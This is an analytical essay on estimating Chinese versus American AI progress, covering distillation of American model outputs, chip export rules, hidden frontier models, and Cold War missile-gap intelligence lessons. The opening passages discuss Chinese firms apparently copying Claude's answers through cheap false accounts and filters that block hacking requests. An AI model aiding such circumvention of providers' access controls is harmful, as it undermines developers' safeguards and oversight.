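The evidence on how much Chinese companies gain from distillation is far weaker. Measuring the gain would require training the same Chinese model with and without the copied data, and CNAS acknowledges that outside analysts have neither the model nor the data. CNAS argues that the companies would be making a "remarkable strategic error" if distillation were not worthwhile. That is reasonable, but false accounts are cheap compared with a training run, so distillation could be worth the money even if it adds only a little.

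### Do K3's hacking scores point to distillation?

The Decoder suggested that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 did much worse at hacking than at general tasks. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so training data copied from Claude would contain few examples of that skill. The testing institutes switched off the American models' safeguards, so they measured abilities that a distiller could hardly have accessed.

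The explanation is plausible, but other explanations also fit the scores. Moonshot may not have tried to make K3 good at hacking, since it published no hacking scores and customers pay for coding and office work. American models had also just made some of their largest jumps in hacking, so any follower would have looked weak that summer.

K3 also did badly on FrontierMath, and DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed badly on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, although safety filters don't stop anyone from asking Claude about mathematics or puzzles. These results count against the copying theory, because copying should leave Chinese models weak mainly where American models refuse to answer. CNAS concludes that either copying or a deliberate focus on useful skills would produce a similar pattern, in which Chinese models do better on practical coding than on abstract puzzles.

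Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made the narrower claim that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable. Because of the June restrictions, Fable 5 had been available for a total of less than three weeks when K3 came out. Moonshot could have used Fable's answers late in training, and MiniMax has shown how fast a distiller can switch models, but Fable had little time to shape most of K3. Older Claude models had been available for much longer.

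K3's hacking scores are therefore only weak evidence. A better test would compare K3's scores on two equally specialised skills, one that Claude demonstrates freely and one that it refuses to demonstrate.

### What happened when access tightened

In autumn 2026 Chinese developers began to lose access to both American chips and answers from American models, which created a messy natural experiment.

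The Commerce Department's new rule took effect on 19 November. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that suppliers of advanced chips now need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will provide a Chinese company with more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is roughly the computing power of 750 H100s, counted across linked sites. Unemployment Labs estimates that K3's training run was far above this limit. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), existing operators have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get licences, and the department will judge applications case by case. Nobody yet knows how much computing power Chinese companies will lose.

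American developers had already begun tightening their defences against distillation. Anthropic described stronger measures in October, and hiding a model's reasoning makes its answers less useful to copy, according to Tom's Hardware.

The two changes should have different effects, depending on what Chinese progress relies on:

| If progress depends mainly on | What should happen | What had happened by early December 2026 |
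|---|---|---|
| Rented American chips | Moonshot, which rents most of its compute abroad, slows most. Delays appear mainly in 2027. | Moonshot reportedly dropped a $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia and looked for capacity in Europe. |
| Copying OpenAI and Anthropic | Delays begin before the chip rule and affect several developers, who turn to less protected models. | Z.ai's GLM-5.5 fell behind schedule. Moonshot reportedly turned to Google's and Meta's models. |
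| The developers' own research | New models keep arriving at about the usual pace and quality. | Z.ai released GLM-5.4 and said that it matched models three to four times its size. |

The delay to GLM-5.5 is the most useful observation so far. Z.ai had planned to release the model in November, so the problem must have begun before the chip rule could have had much effect. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters, in the report carried by The Business Times, that better defences against distillation were partly responsible. But GLM-5.5 has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as GLM-5.4, and that increase could cause delays by itself. The source was also unnamed, and a company would find it less embarrassing to blame American restrictions than to admit engineering trouble.

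Moonshot's recent releases provide little evidence about the chip rule's effect. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in the autumn, but it started from the same random weights as K3, and Unemployment Labs thinks it may be K3 with further training. Moonshot could therefore have made it without another full-scale training run.

The next test is Moonshot's Kimi K4, which would arrive in January 2027 if the company kept to its pace of one major model about every six months. A person with knowledge of the company expected it around the middle of the year, and said the usual interval could double if Moonshot lost all its overseas computing. Another said the defences against distillation had also slowed the company, so a late K4 would not show which restriction mattered more.

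DeepSeek may be a more useful comparison, because it is moving to Huawei's chips and should depend less on rented American ones. If DeepSeek keeps its pace while Moonshot slows, the chip rule is the more likely cause of Moonshot's slowdown. If both slow, the cause could be the loss of American models' answers, but DeepSeek's switch to Huawei could also explain its slowdown, since Huawei's next chip is many times slower than Nvidia's latest.

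## How does American progress look from China?

Chinese developers have less evidence about American models than American analysts have about Chinese ones. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own servers, but a tester in Beijing can't do the same with Claude because the leading American companies keep the weights of their best models private.

Observers in China can try the American models on sale. Xianyu, a Chinese technology writer interviewed in ChinaTalk's *Roasting China's AI Industry*, said any ordinary person could use and describe even the most advanced AI, including GPT-6, for perhaps $20 or $100. But a user who reaches an American model through an intermediary can't always be sure which model is answering.

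Anthropic's November 2026 launch shows how much a Chinese observer has to take on trust. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, paying subscribers get Fable 5.2, while organisations have to apply for Mythos 5.2, a less restricted counterpart. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2 attempted to model 34 capsids, protein shells that can carry gene therapies, and modelled 28 accurately. A Chinese laboratory without access to Mythos cannot repeat that test. If it could get a Fable account and pay for the usage, it could attempt something like Anthropic's other demonstration, in which Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 agents for eight days and wrote a working operating system.

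Chinese observers also read system cards, the reports that developers publish on a model's abilities and risks. Outside bodies such as UK AISI tested Anthropic's November models before release, which makes the company's claims more credible. But a Chinese agency can't turn off the models' safeguards to check the results unless Anthropic cooperates.

A few people in China know the American laboratories from having worked in them. Yao Shunyu, for example, worked at OpenAI before he became Tencent's chief AI scientist. But such moves are fairly rare. Qian cites research that followed 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 were still at one in 2025.

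Even when the model is not released, a result such as OpenAI's mathematics papers can help Chinese developers. According to ChinaTalk, Yao told the January 2026 summit in Beijing that once others have proved a method works, Chinese teams are confident they can work it out within a few months. They are more reluctant to take on problems such as long-term memory, where nobody knows whether success is possible.

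### Tang Jie's warning and his forecast

Tang Jie, the founder of Z.ai, made the best-known Chinese assessment of hidden American progress at the same summit. It has appeared in English in two versions. In ChinaTalk's translation, he said the gap "might still be widening" because American models are mostly closed-source, and that Chinese developers were releasing open models to make themselves feel good. eWeek quotes him as saying the United States has many models it has not released to the public.

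Public comparisons already include closed models that are on sale, so only the second version gives a reason to think that public tests understate the American lead. ChinaTalk worked from a published transcript, so its wording is probably closer to what Tang said.

Either way, the argument is incomplete, because unreleased American models would make the true gap longer than it looks without necessarily widening it. The gap widens only if the hidden part grows faster than the visible part shrinks, which would require American developers to hold models back for longer than before. Some did later in the year, when Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to partners and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, so Tang's worry looks better founded now than it did in January.

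Other speakers were gloomy too. Lin Junyang of Alibaba thought American compute might be 10 to 100 times China's. If effective compute grows 13-fold a year, that ratio implies a lag of 11 to 22 months by the formula in the previous section, well above any lag testers have measured. Lin may have been speaking loosely, or Chinese developers may be making up much of the difference in other ways. Researchers at the summit put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at less than 20%, according to eWeek. Yao was more hopeful. Executives who want more chips have a reason to stress the shortage, but these men also knew their own companies' computing budgets.

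By June, Tang sounded more confident. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 had just taken second place in a global ranking, and Elon Musk posted on X that a Chinese rival to Anthropic's Fable 5 would arrive "Probably Q1". Tang replied that it "won't take that long", according to Tom's Hardware's *CEO of Chinese Anthropic rival tells Elon Musk that China will have*.

That reply has become a stronger claim as others have reported it. Shen, in *China AI ready to match Anthropic's Fable 5*, reported it as a forecast for the end of 2026, which is a fair reading, since anything earlier than the first quarter of 2027 falls in 2026. In July, ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reported that Tang had predicted a model on a par with Mythos by then. This is a bigger claim, because a model could match the public Fable, which refuses offensive hacking work, and still be far worse than Mythos at hacking.

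The forecast was less bold than it sounded. Fable 5 came out on 9 June, so matching it by the end of December would put China less than seven months behind, about its average lag since 2023. But the trend lines that scaling01 fitted in July suggested that China would match Mythos Preview in March 2027, which is closer to Musk's guess.

On the public evidence, Chinese developers had not met the forecast by early December. Their best models matched American ones from about six and a half months earlier, around late May 2026. That put them just short of Fable 5, but close enough for measurement error to matter. In hacking, the stricter test, Kimi K3 was far behind in July, and nothing published since suggests that a Chinese model has caught up with Mythos.

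Z.ai's best hope was GLM-5.5, which it wanted to finish training and release by the end of the year. But a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the launch could slip to the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to The Business Times. If GLM-5.5 turns out to be the Chinese equivalent of Fable, Musk's date will have been more accurate.

GLM-5.4, which Z.ai released in November, doesn't settle the matter. Xataka's *China se hizo un hueco regalando sus modelos de IA* noted that Z.ai released it without benchmark results or weights. On one early independent test, it took 431 minutes, compared with 109 for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, and used about 15 times as many tokens. Fable 5 has also had two successors. On FrontierSWE v2, a coding benchmark, Fable 5.1 scored 56.3% and Fable 5.2 scored 69.9%. A Chinese developer that matched Fable 5 in December would therefore still be two versions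 behind.

### Chinese reactions to Mythos

The most quoted Chinese reaction to Mythos Preview appears in Anthropic's *2028* (2026), an essay on competition with China. An unnamed Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted "a fully automatic Gatling gun". The comparison fits a model that could find and exploit flaws by itself. But the quotation is weak evidence of wider Chinese opinion, because it comes from one alarmed analyst and Anthropic chose it for an essay arguing that America should extend its lead.

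The analyst did have some evidence that didn't depend on Anthropic's word. According to Anthropic, the makers of the Firefox browser, with access to Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in April than in all of 2025. Firefox's code is open, so people in China could look at the fixes themselves.

Chinese officials were more guarded. A week after Fable's first release in June, Zhou Haibing, a vice minister at China's main economic planning agency, said that China would control AI risks, strengthen prevention and explore cooperation on oversight. In July President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI must always remain under human control. ChinaTalk quotes both statements, and neither mentions Mythos. A ChinaTalk writer suspects that Xi's speech was partly meant for a foreign audience, and compares it with his 2017 speech at Davos, after which China began a campaign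 of economic coercion. There is firmer evidence of alarm in the September article in which China's minister of state security named Claude and GPT.

At first, the alarm did not seem to slow Chinese releases. Z.ai and Moonshot published GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 after Mythos appeared, apparently without close official scrutiny. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese developers were trying to close the gap in self-improving AI, meaning systems that help build better successors.

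Z.ai later showed some caution about releasing weights. It published GLM-5.3's weights under a licence that requires a security review from service providers with revenue above $10 billion, and it is withholding GLM-5.4's weights until it finishes strengthening the model's safeguards. Xataka suspects that Z.ai mainly wants customers to pay, a motive that is hard for outsiders to separate from concern about safety.

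### Is China racing to human-level AI?

Most specialists who study Chinese policy documents agree with Chan that Beijing wants AI used throughout the economy and is not running a crash programme to build AGI. Chan says robots are a major priority of the latest five-year plan and a key target for a new $138 billion state venture fund. He described one programme as "Manhattan Project-like", but its purpose is to make China self-sufficient in chips.

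Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and the independent researcher Kristy Loke reached a similar conclusion in The Wire China in 2025. They found no sign that China was investing heavily in a Manhattan-type project for AGI, and wrote that most of its influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent. They argued that the real race was between American companies, which used the threat of Chinese AGI to argue against regulation. Both favour cooperation with China. Their article predates Mythos, so it can't show whether Mythos changed minds in Beijing.

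*Two Loops* (2026), written for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on security risks from China, also stresses industry. It describes a cycle in which Chinese manufacturers deploy AI and collect industrial data in the process. Open models need less compute to deploy, so this cycle depends less and less on the best chips. The paper treats the strategy as a threat that American export controls may miss. The China scholar Rogier Creemers told DW that Chinese open models also create overseas markets for Chinese technology.

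People who see a race cite the stated goals of Chinese laboratory leaders. At the January summit, Yang Zhilin, the head of Moonshot, quoted an exchange with his company's chatbot to the effect that giving up on AGI would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation. As further evidence, Anthropic says that the Chinese military is already buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles, and that Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and semiconductors.

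These facts are weak evidence that the state is racing to AGI. An army can want drone swarms without wanting AGI, and a government also needs chips to put robots in every factory. Yang's remark is good evidence of Moonshot's ambitions, but Moonshot is a startup that rents its compute. Anthropic itself objects to the word "race" because it suggests a finish line, and warns that China could gain the advantage by adopting slightly weaker models faster. Anthropic therefore disagrees with Chan partly about how dangerous China's strategy is, and less about what the strategy consists of.

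Most likely, several Chinese companies are trying to build AGI while their government concentrates on industrial use and chips. That could change, and the public might not hear about it. Irene Zhang of ChinaTalk notes that China kept "Two Bombs, One Satellite", its nuclear, missile and space programme, highly classified in its early years. She thinks a frontier model would be easier to hide than a mine or a factory, because satellite pictures of a data centre don't show which chips are inside. The main difficulty would be finding staff, because China has few star researchers and they know one another. Zhang gave a 45% chance that Beijing would keep a Mythos-level model inside laboratories and ministries. Three of her colleagues put it at 10% to 20%.

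### Mirror-imaging

Mirror-imaging is the error of assuming that a rival wants what you want. Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, gives an American example in a letter quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*. He says that only people in San Francisco insist that Beijing wants Taiwan for its AI chips. Beijing had wanted the island for about seven decades before people were talking about AI, and an army cannot seize a chip factory in working order. The people making this claim depend on those chips for their own work, and they assumed that Beijing's plans depended on them too.

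The belief that China must be racing to AGI can come from the same habit. Wang traces much of Silicon Valley's thinking to the idea of a "decisive strategic advantage", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom described in 2014 as a technological lead large enough for complete world domination. Anyone who expects AGI to bring such an advantage will think every sensible government must race for it, and may dismiss Beijing's talk of using AI in factories and hospitals as a cover story. A government that doubts AGI is close has no such reason to race.

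Beijing's view of closed American models may be a Chinese example. Chinese state media say that China "does not pursue technological blockades", according to DW, and officials responded to American complaints about distillation by accusing the United States of seeking a monopoly. The Chinese state helps decide which technologies go abroad, so an official there could easily see closed weights as Washington's policy. But American companies close their models largely to make money from them, and Xataka notes that Nvidia and Microsoft defend open weights. This example is less certain than Wang's because state media may be criticizing a rival rather than expressing a real belief. The complaint about blockades is accurate for chips, whose sales the US government does restrict.

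### Evidence that would separate the two readings

The useful evidence is whatever would look different if Beijing were racing:

| Evidence | If Beijing mainly wants wide use | If Beijing is racing to AGI | Public signs by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce chips | Companies use most of them to serve customers | Officials move them to one or two laboratories for training | Alibaba's went mostly to customers in January; Moonshot was looking abroad |
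| State money | Robots, factories and chipmaking | Huge training clusters as well | Mostly robots and chipmaking |
| Leading researchers | They publish and speak freely | Some drop out of public view | Tang, Yang and Yao all spoke publicly during the year |
| Best models | Developers sell or publish them worldwide | The state keeps them at home | Kimi K3 is open; officials have discussed limits on foreign access |

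How a government treats its best models is the weakest of these tests, because a government that feared hackers would also keep a Mythos-level model at home, even if it didn't care about AGI. How it uses its chips is a better test, because a chip training a frontier model can't serve a factory or a hospital at the same time.

The American chip rule of November 2026 has made that test more informative. A person with knowledge of Moonshot told Reuters, in the report carried by The Business Times, that computing capacity available in China could not replace what the company rents overseas. A government in a hurry to reach AGI could order bigger companies to hand over some of their chips. By the end of November, Moonshot was instead trying to rent capacity in Europe and planning to approach Chinese chipmakers itself, which suggests that no emergency effort had begun, at least not one that included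 Moonshot. If officials start moving other companies' chips to Moonshot or Z.ai in 2027, the evidence that the Chinese state is racing to AGI will be much stronger. This test could miss a secret programme with its own chips.

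## What does Cold War intelligence teach?

American intelligence agencies faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when they had to estimate how many long-range nuclear weapons the Soviet Union was building behind closed borders. They made several large mistakes, overestimating the Soviets in some cases and underestimating them in others. The US government has since declassified many of the estimates, so anyone can compare them with what the Soviet Union actually built, which nobody can do yet for estimates of secret AI models.

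### How the agencies made an estimate

A National Intelligence Estimate is a joint judgement by the US intelligence agencies, written for the president and other senior officials. CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970) describes how the agencies produced one. Each agency sent in what it knew, and a Board of National Estimates, which worked for the director of central intelligence (also the head of the CIA), turned these contributions into a draft. The heads of the agencies then met to approve the text or object to it. On missiles, the drafters also used a committee of technical specialists and outside experts, 40 of them in 1958–59.

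An agency that disagreed with an estimate could add a footnote with its own view. The main text of CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, from August 1960, treats the direct evidence on Soviet missile deployment as insufficient. The Army's intelligence chief replied in a footnote that much of this evidence was negative, and that rejecting it led to "unrealistic over-estimation". In another footnote, the Air Force's intelligence chief objected that the Soviet Union would seek military superiority, not just the ability to deter an American attack. In *Closing the Missile Gap*, a history written for the CIA, Parkinson and Potter (1975) counted 36 dissenting footnotes in the August 1960 estimate. In June, the following year, the CIA gave the dissenters, including the State Department and the Army, sections of their own (CIA, 1961).

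The armed services strongly influenced these estimates. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird and Bird) explains that the rules of the early 1950s made the services responsible for military intelligence and limited the CIA to economic and scientific work. The Army, Navy and Air Force were therefore making threat estimates that would affect their own shares of the defence budget.

Parkinson and Potter describe an exception to the claim in the CIA's 1970 history that the agencies shared all their evidence. In early 1960 the Air Force was keeping a long list of suspected Soviet launch sites largely to itself. The chairman of the missile committee, an Air Force colonel, had to make a formal request before his own service would hand over its evidence.

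### The bomber gap

In 1954 US intelligence agencies expected the Soviet Union to have about 100 long-range jet bombers by mid-1959. At an air show in 1955, the Soviets apparently flew the same 10 Bison bombers past the reviewing stand in different formations. According to CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, observers thought they had seen at least 20. Some of any air force's planes are always out of service, so analysts reasoned that the Soviets could have as many as 40. A second new bomber, the Bear, appeared at another show that summer.

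In March 1956 the agencies forecast 400 Bisons and 300 Bears in service by mid-1959. The Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bisons in total and kept about 100 Bears in service. The forecast from before the air show had been much closer.

The 1956 estimate included a warning that it was uncertain whether the Soviet Union would have these forces, and that it might decide to concentrate on missiles instead. The Soviet Union did concentrate on missiles, but the warning would have been little help to anyone who planned around the figures of 400 and 300.

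By 1958 analysts had brought their bomber forecasts close to reality, but the correction contributed to their next mistake. According to the CIA, they presumed that the Soviets had cut back on bombers to build missiles. They were right that the Soviets had given missiles priority but badly wrong about how fast the missiles would follow.

### The forecasts of Soviet missiles

In March 1957, CIA's *Soviet Capabilities and Probable Programs in the Guided Missile Field* acknowledged that "positive intelligence is minimal" in that field. That August the Soviet Union announced its first successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. In October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Ryan and Keeley report in *Sputnik and US Intelligence* that Andrew Goodpaster, an aide to President Dwight Eisenhower,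 later said Sputnik itself had not worried the president but mattered because of what it revealed about Soviet long-range missiles.

In December 1957, US intelligence agencies changed their estimate of when the first usable Soviet ICBMs would appear from 1960 or 1961 to between mid-1958 and mid-1959. CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957) defined a first capability as 10 missiles with trained crews at finished sites, and a substantial one as 500, but called both numbers arbitrary. It estimated that, after the first 10, the Soviet Union could have 100 missiles in about a year and 500 in two or at most three years.

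These figures described what Soviet factories and builders could achieve. But the authors also believed that the Soviet Union would try to get a large force as fast as possible. Anyone who accepted that would read the maximum as a forecast and expect 500 missiles as early as mid-1960.

Soviet leaders encouraged this view. In February 1959 the Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs. A CIA paper that June accepted the claim as fact. The Soviets had some credibility, because their announcement of the 1957 missile test had been true, and the December 1957 estimate had noted that such statements usually rested on real achievements. But a claim about mass production was much harder to check than one about a test, which American radar and radio receivers could help to confirm.

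In November 1958 a panel of American missile experts expected 20 to 30 more Soviet ICBM tests by the following July. By August 1959 there had been only 15. From this the panel concluded that the Soviets were moving at a deliberate pace, not running a crash programme, but it still thought they could have 400 to 500 missiles ready by late 1962.

From February 1960, the estimates counted launchers (launch pads with their supporting equipment) because a missile is of little use without one. The table shows how the forecasts for mid-1963 changed.

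| Date of estimate | Main forecast for mid-1963 | Air Force | Army and Navy |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 350–450 | 640 | Low end of the main forecast |
| August 1960 | 400 (the CIA director's choice) | 700 | 200 |
| June 1961 | 150–300 | 550 | 100–200 |
| September 1961 | 75–125 | about 250 | Agreed with the main forecast |
| Actual number | 91 | 91 | 91 |

The forecasts for mid-1961 were even worse. In February 1960 the agencies expected 140 to 200 Soviet launchers by then. In June 1961 their main estimate of the current number was still 50 to 100. Parkinson and Potter put the actual number at four.

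### From what the Soviets could do to what they would do

In January 1960 the new defence secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that there was no missile gap. A year earlier, his predecessor had said that the Soviets could soon have three times as many missiles as the United States. Gates explained that the intelligence agencies had switched from estimating what the Soviet Union could do to estimating what it intended to do. Senators suspected that the administration had changed the method to make the gap disappear, and they questioned the CIA director, Allen Dulles, for most of a day.

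The new approach was better in principle, since a country rarely builds everything it can. But the agencies had almost no evidence of Soviet plans. For the August 1960 estimate, they calculated how many missiles the Soviets would need to destroy American bomber bases in a first salvo. The answer changed so much with the assumptions that the agencies decided it was not a reliable basis for estimating Soviet plans.

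Caution also raised the estimates. In a footnote to the same estimate, the Army's intelligence chief wrote that on 1 January 1960 the Soviets had only an emergency ability to fire a few ICBMs, probably from test facilities. But he accepted that it was prudent, for planning purposes, to assume that they had a small operational force by then. This assumption is sensible for defence planning, because being unprepared could be disastrous, but it is misleading in an intelligence estimate when readers take it for the most likely case.

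### The Air Force's interest in high figures

The Air Force believed the Soviet Union wanted decisive superiority and that American intelligence was missing the evidence. Its generals publicly challenged Eisenhower's defence policy, often with support from senators including Lyndon Johnson and John F. Kennedy. Bird and Bird observe that the most exaggerated estimates came from the service most likely to benefit from a larger threat.

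But self-interest explains the differences between the agencies' estimates better than the error they shared. In February 1960 the Air Force expected 185 launchers by mid-1961, within the range of 140 to 200 that the other agencies had accepted. The CIA had no bombers or missiles to buy, yet it was still wrong by a factor of at least 35. The Army and Navy came closest in most of the later estimates, but a low figure suited them because they competed with the Air Force for money.

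The Army also had a better argument, because it treated the repeated failure to find launch sites as evidence that few existed, while the other agencies mostly treated it as a gap in their knowledge. British analysts estimated the Soviet ICBM force more accurately from very similar raw intelligence, though they did worse on medium-range missiles. The American agencies could therefore have reached lower figures without new evidence.

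### What the photographs showed

The U-2, a high-altitude American spy plane, took good photographs of the Soviet missile test ranges but covered little of the territory where the Soviets might have deployed ICBMs. Eisenhower stopped the flights over the Soviet Union for 16 months at the height of the controversy because of the political risk. By April 1960 a working group had assessed about 95 possible launch sites. It confirmed only the test range at Tyuratam, listed four other sites as possible, and found no operational ICBM outside the test range.

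Anyone who believed in a large Soviet force could say that the missiles were somewhere the U-2 had not flown. Edward Proctor and Roland Inlow, who led the CIA's work on the problem, looked for other signs. They asked American contractors what it took to deploy missiles in the United States. Inlow used their answers to calculate that the forecast Soviet force would require up to 500,000 construction workers and many factories. A project of that size should have left many visible signs, and Proctor and Inlow could not explain why they saw so few.

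The CIA responded by assigning more people. In early 1960 it had the equivalent of 10 to 12 analysts working full-time on Soviet ICBM deployment, and that April it set up a task force of about 30. Inlow had warned that doubling or tripling the staff would probably not speed things up much over the next year or two. After six months, Proctor reported no major breakthrough and could not yet foresee one. The analysts needed new evidence more than extra staff to study what they already had.

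American analysts lost their best source on 1 May 1960, when the Soviets shot down a U-2 on its way to photograph suspected ICBM sites at Plesetsk and Yur'ya, and the flights over the Soviet Union ended. In August, the first successful Corona spy satellite returned more usable photographs of the country than all 24 U-2 flights together. Corona's early pictures were less sharp than the U-2's but covered far more ground. By the summer of 1961, analysts had used satellite photographs to identify new ICBM complexes and rule out many suspected sites.

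Human sources supported what the photographs showed. In spring 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence colonel spying for Britain and the United States, told his handlers that the missile gap was a hoax. Khrushchev wanted the world to believe in a huge ICBM force that barely existed. Penkovsky's word alone would not have been enough, since he could have been mistaken or planted by the Soviets.

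In September the agencies cut their estimate of the current Soviet force to between 10 and 25 launchers. By then, according to CIA's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where ICBMs were most likely to be, and had found five confirmed or possible complexes.

A rough calculation shows why this was convincing. The new complexes had about eight launchers each, so a force of 200 would have needed 25 complexes. If each had a 50% chance of being in an area the agencies could see, the chance of finding five or fewer would have been about one in 500. The Soviets did not scatter their sites at random, so the true figure would be different, but once the agencies knew how much they had searched, their failure to find more missiles became strong evidence. The Air Force still disagreed and estimated that the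 Soviets already had about 50 launchers.

### Why the missiles were not there

The first Soviet ICBM, which the Americans called the SS-6, was an excellent rocket but a poor weapon, because crews could not leave its extremely cold fuel in the missile for long and each launch site needed a huge amount of equipment. The agencies later concluded that, in about 1958, Soviet leaders had decided to deploy only a few and wait for a smaller missile. American analysts had seen that the SS-6 flew well and that the Soviets kept testing it, so they had assumed the Soviets would deploy it widely.

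The Soviets were, however, building medium-range missiles in large numbers, and Europe faced much more of their missile build-up than America did. The September 1961 estimate put the number of operational launchers at 250 to 300, most within range of America's allies in Europe. This was about the same number as before, but analysts were now more certain of it.

The missile gap in fact favoured the United States, probably from as early as 1959, according to Bird and Bird. The American public compared high forecasts of Soviet missiles with a pessimistic view of American ones, partly because American launch failures made the news. After the Soviet successes of 1957, the United States started or accelerated about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. Khrushchev's boasts won him some prestige, but they probably also helped to keep those programmes funded.

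### The German bomb and the first Soviet one

Fear of a German atomic bomb had led to an earlier overestimate. Albert Einstein warned President Franklin Roosevelt in 1939 that such a bomb might be possible. He told Newsweek in 1947 that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" had he known Germany would fail. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), who cite the remark in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, think uncertainty about German progress was part of the reason the Manhattan Project put speed ahead of safety. Some of its physicists worried until the first test that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, although calculations had shown this was very unlikely.

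Late in 1944, an American intelligence mission in Europe captured documents showing that Germany was far from building an atomic bomb. The discovery came too late to change much. The Manhattan Project continued because it had its own momentum by then and the United States was still at war with Japan.

American analysts made the opposite mistake with the first Soviet atomic bomb, which came sooner than they expected. In 1949 the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1950 the earliest possible one. The Soviet Union tested its bomb on 29 August 1949. Spies inside the Manhattan Project had given Soviet scientists detailed information about the American design, and the Soviet government had made the work a top priority. The Americans also had too little information about Soviet uranium supplies and factories to judge how fast the work was going.

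### The hidden biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments had suspicions, but they did not learn how large the programme was until one of its leading scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. A biological weapons laboratory is harder to identify than a missile base because it can look like a vaccine plant and uses much of the same equipment.

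The Americans failed to see the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme, and the Soviets misjudged the Americans too. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Soviet biologists said they had favoured speed over safety partly because the United States might catch up. But the United States had already ended its programme, having renounced biological weapons in 1969.

### The 1960s build-up and Team B

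After the missile gap, the agencies began to underestimate the Soviet ICBM force. In 1964 they expected "some hundreds" of launchers by the end of the decade (CIA, 1964). CIA's *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack* (1972) counted 1,527 in October 1972. The dates do not match exactly, but the force had clearly grown well beyond the forecast. Satellites had largely solved the problem of counting existing launchers, but they could not show whether Soviet leaders had decided to build more.

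Critics used this record to argue that the CIA was too complacent. In 1976 its director, George H. W. Bush, let teams of outsiders examine the classified evidence and write competing assessments. The Harvard historian Richard Pipes led the best-known team, often called Team B. It concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking superiority and the ability to fight and win a nuclear war. It accused the CIA of mirror-imaging, or assuming that the Soviets thought about nuclear weapons as Americans did.

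Defenders of Team B say it exposed a real weakness. The agencies had underestimated the Soviet build-up of the 1960s, and Soviet military writers did discuss how to fight a nuclear war. Critics reply that Bush's office filled the team with people already known for hawkish views, and that the team overestimated particular weapons, including the Backfire bomber. Team B also treated the lack of evidence for a new Soviet system for finding submarines as a sign that the Soviets might have deployed one secretly. The Air Force had defended its missile forecasts in much the same way.

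The critics have the better case on the specific forecasts, but Team B was right that the CIA should have tested its assumptions about Soviet goals. A fairer exercise would have included another team that suspected the CIA of overestimating the Soviets. With only one outside team examining Soviet goals, the exercise could easily replace one set of untested assumptions with another.

### How far does the comparison with AI hold?

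The biggest difference from the Cold War is that some AI developers publish their models' weights. Outsiders can expose an exaggerated claim about an open-weight model within days. American engineers in 1960 had no Soviet ICBM to take apart, and Khrushchev's claim about mass-producing missiles went unrefuted for more than two years because nobody outside the Soviet Union could check it.

A developer could still bluff about an unreleased model, and Cold War analysts faced a similar problem. In February 1961 Sherman Kent, who chaired the Board of National Estimates, drafted a note on what the agencies knew. They had watched Soviet tests and felt fairly sure of the missile's range and other characteristics. Their evidence on production and deployment was so poor that he would have preferred to give no numbers, but they gave them because the threat was too important to ignore.

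Analysts of Chinese AI can likewise measure released models fairly well, but they know little about unreleased models or how many copies of a model a government could run. Good measurements of a released model can make guesses about the rest seem more reliable than they are, much as good data on the SS-6's test flights did.

AI models are also harder to count than missiles. A launcher stays in one place, and in 1961 analysts thought a Soviet site would take at least 18 months to build. Anyone with a model's weights can copy them in hours, and an agency that improves the copy may leave no sign visible to satellites. But training a frontier model or running it for millions of people requires large data centres, which also stay in one place. Cold War methods therefore suit data centres better than they suit models.

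Even data centres are only a partial match, because a photograph does not show which chips are inside. The top of Epoch AI's range for smuggled computing power was 5.5 times the bottom, a wider gap than in August 1960, when the Air Force's forecast of 700 launchers was 3.5 times the Army's and Navy's.

An AI estimate also goes out of date faster than a missile estimate. The agencies took almost four years, from December 1957 to September 1961, to correct their forecasts of Soviet ICBMs. Chinese models are only six to seven months behind American ones, so an uncorrected AI estimate would be useless long before four years had passed. But frequent releases give analysts more chances to find their mistakes. Analysts can't regularly check forecasts about secret models this way, so errors about them could last much longer.

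Finally, private companies know much of what governments need to know. In 1960 the American government bought its missiles from contractors and could ask them how the missiles were built. Today it depends on American companies to tell it about their unreleased models. It could therefore misjudge American AI capabilities as well as Chinese ones.

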